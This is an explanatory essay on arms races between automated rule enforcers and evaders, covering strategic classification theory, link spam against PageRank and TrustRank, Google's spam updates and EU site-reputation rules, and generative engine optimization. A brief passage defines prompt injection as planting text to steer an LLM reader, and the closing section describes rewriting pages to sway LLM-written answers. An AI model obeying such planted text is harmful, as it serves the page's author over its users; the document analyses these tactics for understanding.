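# Arms races when both rule enforcement and rule evasion are automated

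## How automated rules get gamed: the basic model

Search engines, content platforms, employers, journals and regulators increasingly use software to apply their rules. The software may rank a page, remove a post, reject an application or pick a firm to audit. The people and firms being judged also use software, either to satisfy the rules or to get around them, and an arms race develops when each side keeps adjusting its software to the other's. Economists and computer scientists have a fairly small body of theory about such contests. Much of it is older than today's AI systems, but it explains a good deal about which rules survive. Below, "enforcer" means the party that applies a rule, and "subjects" means the parties it judges.

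Job applications can be automated on both sides. 404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’* describes how, by October 2024, a reporter could start a bot with one command and eat breakfast while it applied for jobs on LinkedIn. The bot opened a listing from a company called Alpha Lion, generated a résumé, wrote a cover letter praising the company's "innovation in sports nutrition" and clicked apply. It got through 17 jobs in an hour. If the company's screening program then gave the letter and résumé a total score below its cutoff and sent a rejection a few minutes later, no person would have written or read the application.

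The second half of that exchange is an illustration, because rejected applicants seldom learn whether software or a person rejected them. In *I was rejected for a job 6 minutes after I applied*, Tony Tellez, an IT professional, says he inferred that AI had screened him out. Business Insider quotes a researcher at a résumé-building company who thinks many job seekers wrongly blame software. Both sides have certainly used AI at the interview stage. *Job Candidate Sends His Own AI Agent to an Interview* (Dorn, 2026) describes an applicant's agent and an AI recruiter mishandling his salary negotiation.

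Automation on both sides first changes the cost of an attempt. In *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform* (Royle, 2026), Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, describes a tool that costs about $20 and applies to every job on his site. Someone who uses it to send a thousand applications pays about two cents for each, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a job is worth the price.

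Automation also lets applicants adapt faster. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) reports that a single prompt makes ChatGPT work every keyword from a job description into a résumé. An applicant can therefore adjust to a new advert in seconds. Cawley's *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (2026) reports that applicants are now rewriting their CVs specifically for AI readers. An employer, by contrast, has to test any change to its screening software and check it against discrimination and data-protection law.

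Employers also receive many applications. An advertised job attracts about 254 applicants on average, according to Greenhouse's own figures. When The Markup, a news organization, advertised for an engineer, it received more than 400 applications within 12 hours, according to its *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026). An editor there read them all himself, but many employers no longer read every application themselves. According to the broadcaster KEYT, a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management found that over half of employers were using AI to recruit in 2025.

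### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Several résumés that The Markup received matched its job advert almost perfectly but described work that had little to do with the stated employer. One applicant claimed to have built data dashboards with journalists while working for a trucking company. A résumé like that has a chance because the employer cannot observe how well someone would do the job. The employer relies instead on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. Gaming means changing what the enforcer observes without improving what the enforcer cares about.

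Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about statistical regularities that policymakers try to use for control. For example, a consumer can raise their credit score by spreading the same spending over several cards, which lowers the share of available credit used on each, but they remain just as likely to default. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), an economic analysis of such scores, uses this example to distinguish a change in the data from a change in the person.

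### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard formal treatment. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as accept and reject. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their own data and get a better decision. The paper's motivating example is school admission. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it to choose students, but parents who learn this can buy books that nobody will read.

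The game has two moves. The enforcer publishes a rule f, which assigns a decision to every possible set of features. A subject with true features x then chooses which features x′ to present, picking the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost, the price of making x look like x′. The enforcer gets credit when its decision about x′ matches the correct decision about the original x. A parent's purchase of books therefore never makes the child a better candidate in this model; all manipulation is gaming. The subject's best reply is easy to describe. Someone who already passes changes nothing. Someone who fails looks for the cheapest x′ that would pass and switches to it if the switch costs less than passing is worth.

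The enforcer commits to a rule f first, knowing how subjects will respond once they see it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The enforcer could instead fit a rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game it, then refit it each time accuracy falls. That process may settle at what Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call a fixed point, where no other rule would do better on the data the current rule produces. A rule at a fixed point can still be poor. An enforcer that commits in advance can choose a rule based on the behavior it will cause, which sometimes means choosing one that fits the existing data poorly.

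The relative speed of the two sides can reverse who leads and who follows. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that updates more slowly ends up as the leader, whatever either side intended. If an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, tailoring a message to today's filter is pointless, and the spammer has to plan for the filter that the provider will build in response. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by going offline together to trigger higher prices and then coming back. Following doesn't necessarily hurt the enforcer. For logistic regression, a common way of turning features into a probability, Zrnic and colleagues prove that under their assumptions both sides do better when the subjects lead. An employer whose applicants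 rewrite their résumés in seconds is the slower side, so it leads, even if it has given no thought to how they will respond.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best rule when costs are "separable", meaning that each state has a value and the cost of a move is the difference between two such values. For example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 50 more books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a deliberately imperfect guess at the spammers' costs. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

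The model assumes that the enforcer knows the manipulation costs, which in the basic version are the same for everyone. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. Its enforcer sees only the manipulated features, learns afterwards whether each decision was right, and adjusts its rule over many rounds. Under certain conditions on the costs, the enforcer's average error approaches that of the best fixed rule it could have chosen, taking into account the different gaming that rule would have provoked. This result is more useful to an email provider with millions of rounds to learn from than to an employer that hires twice a year.

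Enforcers often respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works reliably, since details leak and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy also prevents the enforcer from predicting how its subjects will respond, because it no longer knows what they think the rule is. Even a small gap between their guess and the real rule can greatly increase errors.

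### A cutoff that everyone can game equally

Take a test on which the enforcer wants to pass everyone whose true score is at least 60. Passing is worth 1 to each subject, and each faked point costs 0.1, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. (Someone who would exactly break even is assumed to fake. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, use this convention, while Hardt and colleagues have such a person stay put. Only borderline cases depend on it.)

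With the cutoff at 60, everyone at 50 or above passes, because people at 50 to 59 fake the points they lack. Raising the cutoff to 70 corrects these mistakes, so that only people at 60 or above pass. Someone at 59 would now need 11 points, at a cost of 1.1, and gives up, while someone at 60 needs 10 and just breaks even. Shen and colleagues derive the general version for rules that weigh many features at once. Only subjects within a fixed distance below the line change their data, so moving the line by that distance undoes the effect.

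The repair harms the people at 60 to 69, who deserved to pass all along but now pass only by faking. Faking subtracts 0.1 from the benefit of passing for someone at 69 and 1.0, the whole benefit, for someone at 60. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that more conservative cutoffs generally help the institution and harm the people it judges. Dong and colleagues raise the same worry about spam filters, where the theoretically best filter may reach its accuracy only if legitimate senders also doctor their mail.

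### Unequal ability to game

Suppose half the subjects now have software that fakes a point for 0.02. They can add up to 50 points, while the other half can still add only 10. If everyone had the software, a cutoff of 110 would select exactly the right people. In this mixed population, that cutoff still selects the right people from the half with the software, but it excludes everyone in the other half whose true score is below 100. The table shows the results at four cutoffs if true scores in both halves are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

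| Cutoff | Lowest true score that passes, at 0.1 a point | Lowest true score that passes, at 0.02 a point | Wrongly passed (share of all subjects) | Wrongly failed (share of all subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 30% | 0% |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| 90 | 80 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 110 | 100 | 60 | 0% | 20% |

No single cutoff gets the error rate below 20%. Moving the cutoff between 70 and 110 changes only which subjects bear the errors. Using two cutoffs, 70 for one half and 110 for the other, would solve the problem, but the enforcer would have to know who has the software, and the subjects who have it have a reason to hide it.

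*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models subjects who differ in what they would do if nobody were watching (their "natural action") and in how easily they can push the observed number up (their "gaming ability"). An observer who sees only the final number cannot separate the two. As the stakes rise, or as the number gets easier to manipulate, it becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Letting more observers use the number can also make it less informative for those who already relied on it, because subjects then gain more from a higher score.

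Their later model puts this in one line:

x = η + mβγ.

Here x is what the enforcer sees, η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy this kind of data is to manipulate, and β is the weight the enforcer's decision puts on x. If γ is the same for everyone, gaming raises every x by the same amount, which the enforcer can subtract. Gaming does more damage if γ varies, because the variation gets mixed into x, and a larger β mixes in more of it.

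An enforcer should therefore give manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the right weight before anyone games the rule is 1, repeated refitting leads to 0.7, and the best weight is about 0.6. If natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the average squared error under the formula is about 30% of the variance in η at a weight of 0.7 and 27% at 0.6. This modest gain takes discipline to keep, because at 0.6 people game less, the data improve, and refitting would give a weight of about 0.75. A bank that kept the lower weight while its competitors did not would lose to them. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) extends the pessimistic side of the argument from weighted scores to every possible screening rule.

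One reply is to make the decision less predictable. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a case in which two groups with different manipulation costs both stop gaming once the score contains enough random error. The test above can be treated the same way. Put the cutoff back at 60 and add random error with a standard deviation of 20 points to every score. One more faked point now raises the chance of passing by slightly less than 0.02 at most, so faking is a bad deal even at the software price, and nobody does it. About 16% of decisions are still wrong, because luck decides the close cases, but that is fewer than 20%, and no one has spent anything on faking. (Random inspection, which checks a sample of cases closely, also deters through chance.)

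However, this remedy is less effective when attempts are cheap. Someone with a true score of 40 has a 16% chance of passing the noisy test on a single try, but an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Randomness helps an enforcer that can limit the number of tries, which is harder when each application costs two cents.

Some evidence suggests that muddling can be harmless or even helpful. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian students, compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for leading universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier families bought preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did in college. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) offers a possible explanation.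 If the people who can easily raise a score also tend to have the quality the enforcer wants, the raised score carries information about that quality. It is doubtful that the Brazilian result carries over to software, because a $20 subscription probably doesn't reflect persistence or teach anything useful, as months of test preparation may. The damage depends on how gaming ability relates to quality, which an enforcer has to measure for each proxy it uses.

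### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal quality even if it produces nothing, provided high-quality people find it easier to take. Such an action is called a costly signal. Frankel and Kartik show that if the enforcer wants to give better outcomes to higher-quality people, and each further step is easier for those people, there is an equilibrium in which the enforcer can infer everyone's quality exactly, however much effort goes into the signal.

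Suppose a job is worth 1, and a carefully tailored cover letter takes effort worth 0.5 for a capable applicant and 1.5 for a weak one. Only capable applicants write the letter, so the employer can identify them by whether they send one, even if the employer doesn't trust its contents. Software then cuts the effort to a tenth, or 0.05 and 0.15. Weak applicants still need three times as much effort, but everyone now writes, so the employer learns nothing from receiving a letter. In principle, the employer could ask for ten letters to restore the original effort. If the software instead reduces the effort to 0.05 for both groups, asking for more letters doesn't help, because any number that deters weak applicants also deters capable ones.

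In the cutoff example, a low cost of faking did no harm to selection as long as it was the same for everyone. When costs differ even slightly between people, a general fall in costs magnifies the difference in their scores. At 0.1 a point, two people whose costs differ by a tenth can add 10 points and about 9, and the difference hardly matters. At 0.001 a point, they can add 1,000 and about 909, and the 91-point gap outweighs nearly everything the test was meant to measure. A general fall in costs also magnifies the enforcer's mistakes, because misjudging the common cost by a tenth puts the cutoff wrong by a similar amount.

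Signaling can be wasteful even when it works. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds that in a winner-take-all contest among N candidates, signaling uses up (N − 1)/N of the surplus. That is half with two candidates, and it would be more than 99% with the 254 applicants for an average Greenhouse job, if hiring worked like the model. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) points out that gaming can also become harder or more expensive again when many people do it. If every parent buys an attic full of books, the price of books rises, and if half a school claims to be top of the class, the university starts checking.

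### Gaming and real improvement

Subjects often respond to a rule by making a real improvement, though the model so far treats every response as waste. A borrower who pays off debt, for example, raises their credit score and also becomes a safer borrower. A good rule would reward paying off debt and ignore moving balances between cards. To write one, the enforcer has to know which features cause the outcome and which are only correlated with it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) proves that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement has to solve a nontrivial causal inference problem. Past data on books and school results, for instance, will not show whether buying books helps. The enforcer has to find out what happens when families who would not otherwise have had books get them, and few enforcers run that kind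 of study before they publish a rule.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write, rewrite, rank and judge documents. LLMs have created a way to game rules without improving anything. It is called prompt injection, and it means placing text in a document to steer the LLM that reads it. This can work because the LLM receives the enforcer's instructions and the subject's document as one stream of text, and may follow a sentence in the document as if the enforcer had written it.

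## Web search: link schemes, mass-produced pages and ranking algorithms

Website owners were planting text to steer software long before LLMs existed. Search engines in the mid-1990s ranked pages mostly by the words on them, so owners repeated popular search terms, sometimes in white text on a white background, which only the software would read. Google still names both tricks in its spam policies. When the company started in 1998, its advantage was that it also counted links from other pages, which owners couldn't simply type in themselves. Owners soon found ways to get links too, and the contest has run for more than 25 years.

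### PageRank and link rings

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Google's founders, described their link-counting method, PageRank, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Each link is a vote, and a vote from a high-scoring page counts for more. In the form most textbooks now use, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q).

N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The formula describes a surfer who clicks a random link on the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. PR(p) is the share of time the surfer spends on p.

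In a web of three pages, suppose A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Every page gets a base score of (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05. A also gets 0.85 of C's score. A's score is split between its two links, so B gets 0.85 of half of it. C gets the same amount from A, plus 0.85 of B's score. Solving the three equations gives 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C.

B ranks last, so its owner creates two new pages, D and E. The owner replaces B's link to C with a link to D, then links D to E and E back to B. Nobody else changes anything, but B rises to first place with 0.296 and A falls to 0.087, because the surfer who enters the ring can leave only by a random jump.

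The weak point is the first term of the formula, which gives every page a small score regardless of its links. A page with no incoming links has a score of 0.15/N. If its owner puts it in a ring of otherwise unlinked pages, every page in the ring rises to 1/N, the average for the whole web. A hub raises the score further. If 1,000 worthless pages all link to one target and the target links back to them, the target's score is about 460 times the average, even with no outside links. The manipulation cost is the price of making 1,000 pages, which is very low because software can make them.

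### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, researchers at Stanford and Yahoo, proposed a fix for PageRank in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). People inspect a small number of sites and pick out good ones as "seeds". The formula stays the same, but the surfer's random jumps land only on the seeds. Trust spreads outward from them along links and weakens with each step. The method relies on good sites seldom linking to spam. The researchers tested it on about 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, an early search engine, using 178 seeds. In a sample they rated by hand, the sites with the highest PageRank included spam, but those with the highest TrustRank included almost none.

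In the example, suppose a person has checked page A and made it the only seed.

| Page | PageRank before the ring | PageRank with the ring | TrustRank with the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.087 | 0.235 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.296 | 0.259 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| D | – | 0.281 | 0.220 |
| E | – | 0.269 | 0.187 |

B still comes first because A links to it and the ring keeps the trust from that link circulating. But the ring can't create trust. If A removed its link, the scores of B, D and E would all drop to zero, even with another thousand pages in the ring.

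Under TrustRank, creating more pages adds no score, so links from trusted sites become valuable. This makes manipulation much harder, but it also means trusted sites can sell those links. Another drawback is that an honest new site scores the same as spam until a trusted site links to it.

### Panda and Penguin

People were mass-producing web pages well before AI could. Around 2010 the best-known "content farm", Demand Media, used software to work out what people were searching for and paid freelancers roughly $15 for an article on each topic. Google responded in February 2011 with an update called Panda, which it said noticeably changed 11.8% of US searches. Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, two of the engineers responsible, told Wired that year how it worked. Google had asked human raters questions such as whether they would give a site their credit card number or trust its medical advice for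 their children. It then built a classifier to reproduce the raters' judgments from features that software could measure.

Panda scored whole sites, so poor pages could lower the ranking of good ones. HubPages, which hosted articles by thousands of amateur writers, responded by moving each writer to a separate subdomain, and the better writers' traffic recovered. The move arguably made the rankings more accurate, but it also showed site owners that a page's location can affect its ranking as much as its content does.

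Penguin followed in April 2012 and mainly targeted link schemes. Google said it affected about 3.1% of English-language searches. Penguin demoted sites that seemed to have bought or manufactured links, and a demoted site stayed down until Google ran the program again, even if the owner had cleaned it up. The last such wait ran from October 2014 to September 2016, when Google made Penguin a continuously running part of its main ranking system. From then on, Penguin mostly gave bad links no credit instead of demoting the whole site.

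### Ignoring bad links or punishing sites for them

Punishing sites for bought links deters buyers far more than ignoring the links does. People in the search industry often cite the 2016 change as proof that ignoring a gamed signal works better than punishing it, which is only partly right. Suppose a bought link costs $10 and is worth $50 to a site if it counts, and Google catches 70% of such links. If Google only ignores the links it catches, the buyer expects a profit of 0.3 × $50 − $10 = $5, and Google would have to catch more than 80% to make buying unprofitable. If getting caught also brings a demotion that costs the site $100, the buyer expects to lose $65.

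Google can see a link but usually can't tell who paid for it. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that thousands of links on unrelated websites had helped the retailer J.C. Penney reach the top of Google's results for searches like "dresses" and "bedding". Penney denied knowing about the links and fired its search consultants. Google demoted it anyway, and within hours it fell from 1st to 71st for one kind of luggage. Penney gained from those links, whoever ordered them, but a business could also buy obviously bad links to a competitor's site to get it demoted. This tactic is known as negative SEO (SEO is search engine optimization, the trade of getting pages to rank well).

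In the same example, suppose a rival gains a quarter of whatever its victim loses and loses a quarter of whatever its victim gains. It would make a profit of nearly $4 on each $10 link it plants, or almost $13 if software cut the price of a link to $1. At that lower price, the policy of ignoring links would also deter buyers only if Google caught more than 98% of the links.

There is little reliable evidence on how often such attacks succeeded. Site owners worried about them, and in October 2012 Google released a tool that let owners "disavow" unwanted links by asking Google to disregard them. Victims still had to find the planted links themselves. Ignoring bad links by default removes most of the reason to plant them, and if Google misjudges an honest link, the site loses only that link's value.

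In 2005 the main search engines agreed to disregard any link tagged "nofollow", and blog software began adding the tag to links in readers' comments. Spammers kept posting anyway, because it was easier for their programs to post everywhere than to check which links counted. More than twenty years later, Google's policies still list forum comments with optimized links as link spam.

Ignoring bad links still hurts sites that relied on them. According to PPC Land (2026), an online trade publication, Google warns that once its systems discount spammy links, a site can't regain the benefit it lost. Google can also still penalize sites for link schemes. It has never published data separating the effect of the 2016 change from that of its other improvements, so the case for ignoring bad links rests mostly on incentives. These favor ignoring violations when outsiders can create the evidence against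 a site, as they can with links, but much less so for a site's own pages, which only the owner can publish unless the site is hacked.

### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues measured how well search engines were coping by tracking the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year, starting in autumn 2022. For comparison, they ran the same searches through a plain word-matching engine on a large archive of web pages. They checked the results for signs of search optimization, affiliate links (which pay the reviewer a commission when a reader buys) and simple or repetitive writing.

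Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in search results did. Higher-ranked pages were on average more optimized, carried more affiliate marketing, and showed signs of lower text quality. Search engine updates reduced affiliate spam, but the improvement tended to be temporary. Google's results improved somewhat over the year by this measure, while text quality declined on all three engines.

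Google replied that product reviews are a small part of search and that the study had found Google doing better than its competitors. Both points are fair. Reviews are also where a good ranking earns the most money, so manipulation is probably worst there. Affiliate links don't by themselves make a review bad. The study covers a period when AI-written pages were only starting to spread, so it mainly shows how well search engines were handling spam before those pages became common.

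### Mass-produced pages and the 2026 spam updates

Google used to prohibit "automatically generated" content designed to manipulate rankings. In March 2024 it replaced that rule with one against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings while offering users little or no value. The rule covers such content "no matter how it's created", so it can apply to a content farm with human writers, and publishing a useful page written by an LLM doesn't necessarily break it. Google said the changes it made that spring reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but didn't publish a method that others could check.

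Under the new wording, Google does not have to prove that software wrote a page, which is hard to do and reveals little about the page's quality. But Google must still judge the page's purpose and usefulness, which it cannot observe directly. Its main program for this is SpamBrain, which it describes as an AI-based spam-prevention system. SpamBrain runs all the time, and Google announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to the system. PPC Land points out that Google has published no details of the system's design or the signals it uses. A site that breaks the rules may have to comply for months before the software restores it.

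Google released four spam updates between January and October 2026. The March update took 19.5 hours and the June update about two days, according to Google's public log. The August update ran from August 18 to August 21 (Google, 2026). The fourth took 13 days and 16 hours and ended on October 8, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*. Google published no list of targets for the August update, but Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, collected observers' reports that it had caught mass-generated AI pages. One site in GSQI's *August 2026 Google spam update case studies*, whose pages combined template text with AI writing, vanished entirely from the results for more than 200,000 searches. A few such cases fit the theory that AI pages were a target, but they can't show how many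 similar pages survived.

SE Ranking, a company that sells rank-tracking software, produced the broadest public measurement of the August 2026 spam update. It recorded Google's US results for 100,000 search terms in 20 industries on August 17 and 22, and compared them with results from July 26 and 31, when no announced update was running. During the update, 16.7% of the pages in the top ten fell out of the top 100, against 9.2% in July, so even in an ordinary five days about one top-ten page in eleven dropped out. Search Engine Land published the figures, and Fernandez (2026), in *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*, discusses their limits. SE Ranking didn't examine which sites fell or what replaced them, and it couldn't distinguish a page that Google had removed from one that had slipped to 101st.

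SE Ranking took its second August reading only a day after the update ended, which may have been too early. Peña de Luna (2026), in *Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one*, followed 608 search terms in Spain through the September update, using a method he had published before seeing the results. During the rollout, 6.8% of the top-ten rankings he tracked dropped out each day, compared with 1.8% normally. Most came back. A week after the update ended, 14 of 391 top-ten rankings were still missing, compared with 11 of 377 over an earlier period of the same length.

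His sample is small and consists mainly of his agency's clients, who are presumably not spammers. It is therefore weak evidence of how much spam Google caught, but more useful evidence of its false-positive rate, the share of rule-abiding cases that an enforcer wrongly flags. If the September update had penalized many legitimate sites, a few more of his should have stayed down. However, his sites did gain fewer new top-ten places than usual, 6 instead of 13.

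The updates missed some spam. PPC Land reports that invented stories about company earnings were still appearing in Google Finance 19 days after the June update ended. The stories came from a domain registered to a foreign notary's office.

### The site reputation policy and European law

The notary's domain had presumably earned some standing before anyone filled it with fake earnings reports. Owners of well-known sites can also rent out their standing, which the search industry calls "parasite SEO". Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site, so a casino review ranks better on a respected newspaper's website than on a site of its own. TrustRank made a trade in links from trusted sites likely, and parasite SEO is the same trade with whole pages.

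In March 2024, Google announced a rule against outside content that a site publishes mainly to exploit the ranking it has already earned, and it tightened the rule that November. Software may pick out a suspicious section, but a person then reviews it and can impose a "manual action", a penalty on that part of the site. Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are an ordinary way to pay for journalism. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a penalty could remove one of those sections from search almost overnight.

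On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to be fair to the businesses that depend on them. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission thought the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Google called the investigation misguided. It faced a fine of up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, and by May 2026 it had offered changes.

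Since August 30, 2026, the consequences have depended on the searcher's location, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). For users outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), a manual action still lowers the section's ranking. For users inside the area, the manual action has no effect, but Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Google had never before varied its spam enforcement by users' location, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate*.

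In Europe, Google may stop giving a section credit for its host's reputation, but it may not add a penalty. Google made a similar choice about links in 2016. The ban on penalties protects publishers whose commercial sections Google misjudges. It also weakens deterrence, partly because the section doesn't lose its host's advantage at once. A company that needs to rank well for only a few weeks might profit before the separation takes effect.

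Google says the change will leave European users with less protection from spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). A Commission spokesman welcomed the end of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers", according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune as *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Now that enforcement differs by region, comparing what users see for the same searches inside and outside the affected area would help settle the disagreement.

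The European case seems to have influenced the rule elsewhere. In November 2024, Google said that no amount of involvement by the host site would excuse the practice. Its reviewers worldwide now consider whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the site. In Google's examples, a newspaper's coupon section passes if the paper curates it, takes responsibility for it and links to it from the homepage. An unsigned article about CBD oil, copied from a marketplace, that no other page on the site links to probably fails.

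### Secrecy and its cost to honest sites

Google publishes its rules in great detail but says little about how its software detects violations. Hardt and colleagues warned that such secrets leak, and in May 2024 internal documentation describing more than 14,000 features of Google's search data became public. It mentioned a site-wide authority score and data on users' clicks, both of which Google had played down in public, but didn't show how much weight each feature carried. People who optimize pages for a living could study the documents closely, while a typical small-business owner probably never heard of them.

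Secrecy hurts honest site owners most when their traffic falls. PPC Land notes that a demotion, removal from Google's index and ordinary fluctuation look much alike on a traffic graph. Timing doesn't reliably distinguish them either. Rankings had also been unstable in the days before August 18, and Google said this was not the spam update, according to *Google Search Update*, a post on a software vendor's blog. An owner who wrongly suspects a penalty may delete useful pages, then wait months to learn that this made no difference.

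Outside measurement doesn't fill the gap very well. In early November 2026, the SE Ranking tracker that Peña de Luna uses showed a car company's main model as low as 41st. Google's reports to the site's owner showed it first or second, and the search was bringing in about 70 clicks a day. The tracker had been showing false losses since late October, so the problem doesn't necessarily affect the August study, but it shows how much outsiders depend on data they can't verify. Google's spam policies also forbid automated searches to check rankings without its permission, so independent monitoring on any scale can break the rules.

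Regulators have started to require more openness about decisions rather than signals, so the new measures reveal little to spammers about SpamBrain. Site owners in the European Economic Area who appeal under the site reputation policy can now get a faster answer with more of the reasoning, and can take a dispute to mediation. In Britain, competition rules require Google to give notice of changes that may shift rankings widely. In November 2026 it announced a general ranking update before releasing it, apparently for the first time in at least two years.

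Explaining decisions does give spammers information they can use to evade the rules. Google's published criteria for site reputation reviews include whether a section's fonts and layout match the rest of the site, whether it names an author, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A spammer can copy a layout, invent an author and have an LLM reword the text for almost nothing. Getting a newspaper's editors to commission and check the work, which is also on Google's list, costs much more and is the item most likely to improve what readers get.

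## AI-written search answers: paid placement and content optimized for language models

Search services increasingly answer questions directly instead of only listing pages. A generative engine retrieves web pages and has an LLM write one answer from them, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Perplexity, and the search functions of ChatGPT and Gemini all work this way. According to figures quoted in *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), generative AI services in China had over 700 million users by the middle of 2026, and about three-quarters of them said they used the services to get questions answered. Whether a company appears in these answers depends on both the search engine that finds pages and the LLM that reads them.

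### How a generative engine builds an answer

Chen, Hong and colleagues examined ten generative search engines in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (2026) and found broadly the same steps in each. The engine first determines whether the user's question requires a search. If so, it usually rewrites the question as one or more queries, sends them to an ordinary search engine or its own index, and collects the resulting pages. It then ranks those pages again and drops some. The LLM reads the rest, writes the answer and cites some of the pages it read.

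A dehumidifier maker can try to influence most of these steps. It can guess how the engine will reword the question and use those words on its page, so that the engine retrieves it. It can pay for articles on sites the engine already treats as reliable. It can lay out its page in a way that the re-ranking software tends to rank higher, and write text that makes the LLM more likely to recommend the product. A page has to pass each step to reach the next. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes most experiments for ignoring this. Researchers give the LLM a fixed set of pages and test whether a rewritten page does better, which assumes that the engine would still have retrieved the page after the rewrite.

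### What rewriting a page achieves

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) in a 2024 paper. The term means writing or placing content so that generative engines cite or recommend it. They had an LLM rewrite web pages in various styles, for example by adding statistics, quotations or citations, and counted how many words of the engine's answer were about each page. Some styles raised that count substantially.

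*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested these rewriting styles and a few others on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, measuring how much earlier the answer cited a page after it was rewritten. Only three of the 54 combinations of style and subject area produced statistically significant gains, all for retail products or video games. The most successful style put a summary written for LLMs at the top of the page. It moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places, with 26% rising, 13% falling and 61% staying where they were. On a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, no style produced a significant gain in any area.

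Moving an unaltered retail page to the top of the list given to the LLM raised it by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much, so traditional search ranking still mattered a great deal. Puerto and colleagues think the 2024 results looked better because of how they were measured, since an answer can include more words about a page without citing it any earlier. Their experiment used two models from 2024, so the exact ratio probably doesn't hold for current engines.

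*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of 15 methods on 729 items, mostly product descriptions, found somewhat larger effects. A rewrite that combined all the styles moved an item up by 12.5% of the list on a small open model, or about one place in a list of ten. Texts produced by one published method rose by an average of 25% of the list when scored with that method's own evaluation script, but the same texts rose by 5% when scored with the shared script. A GEO agency's claim to raise visibility by some percentage therefore means little unless the agency explains how it measured the gain.

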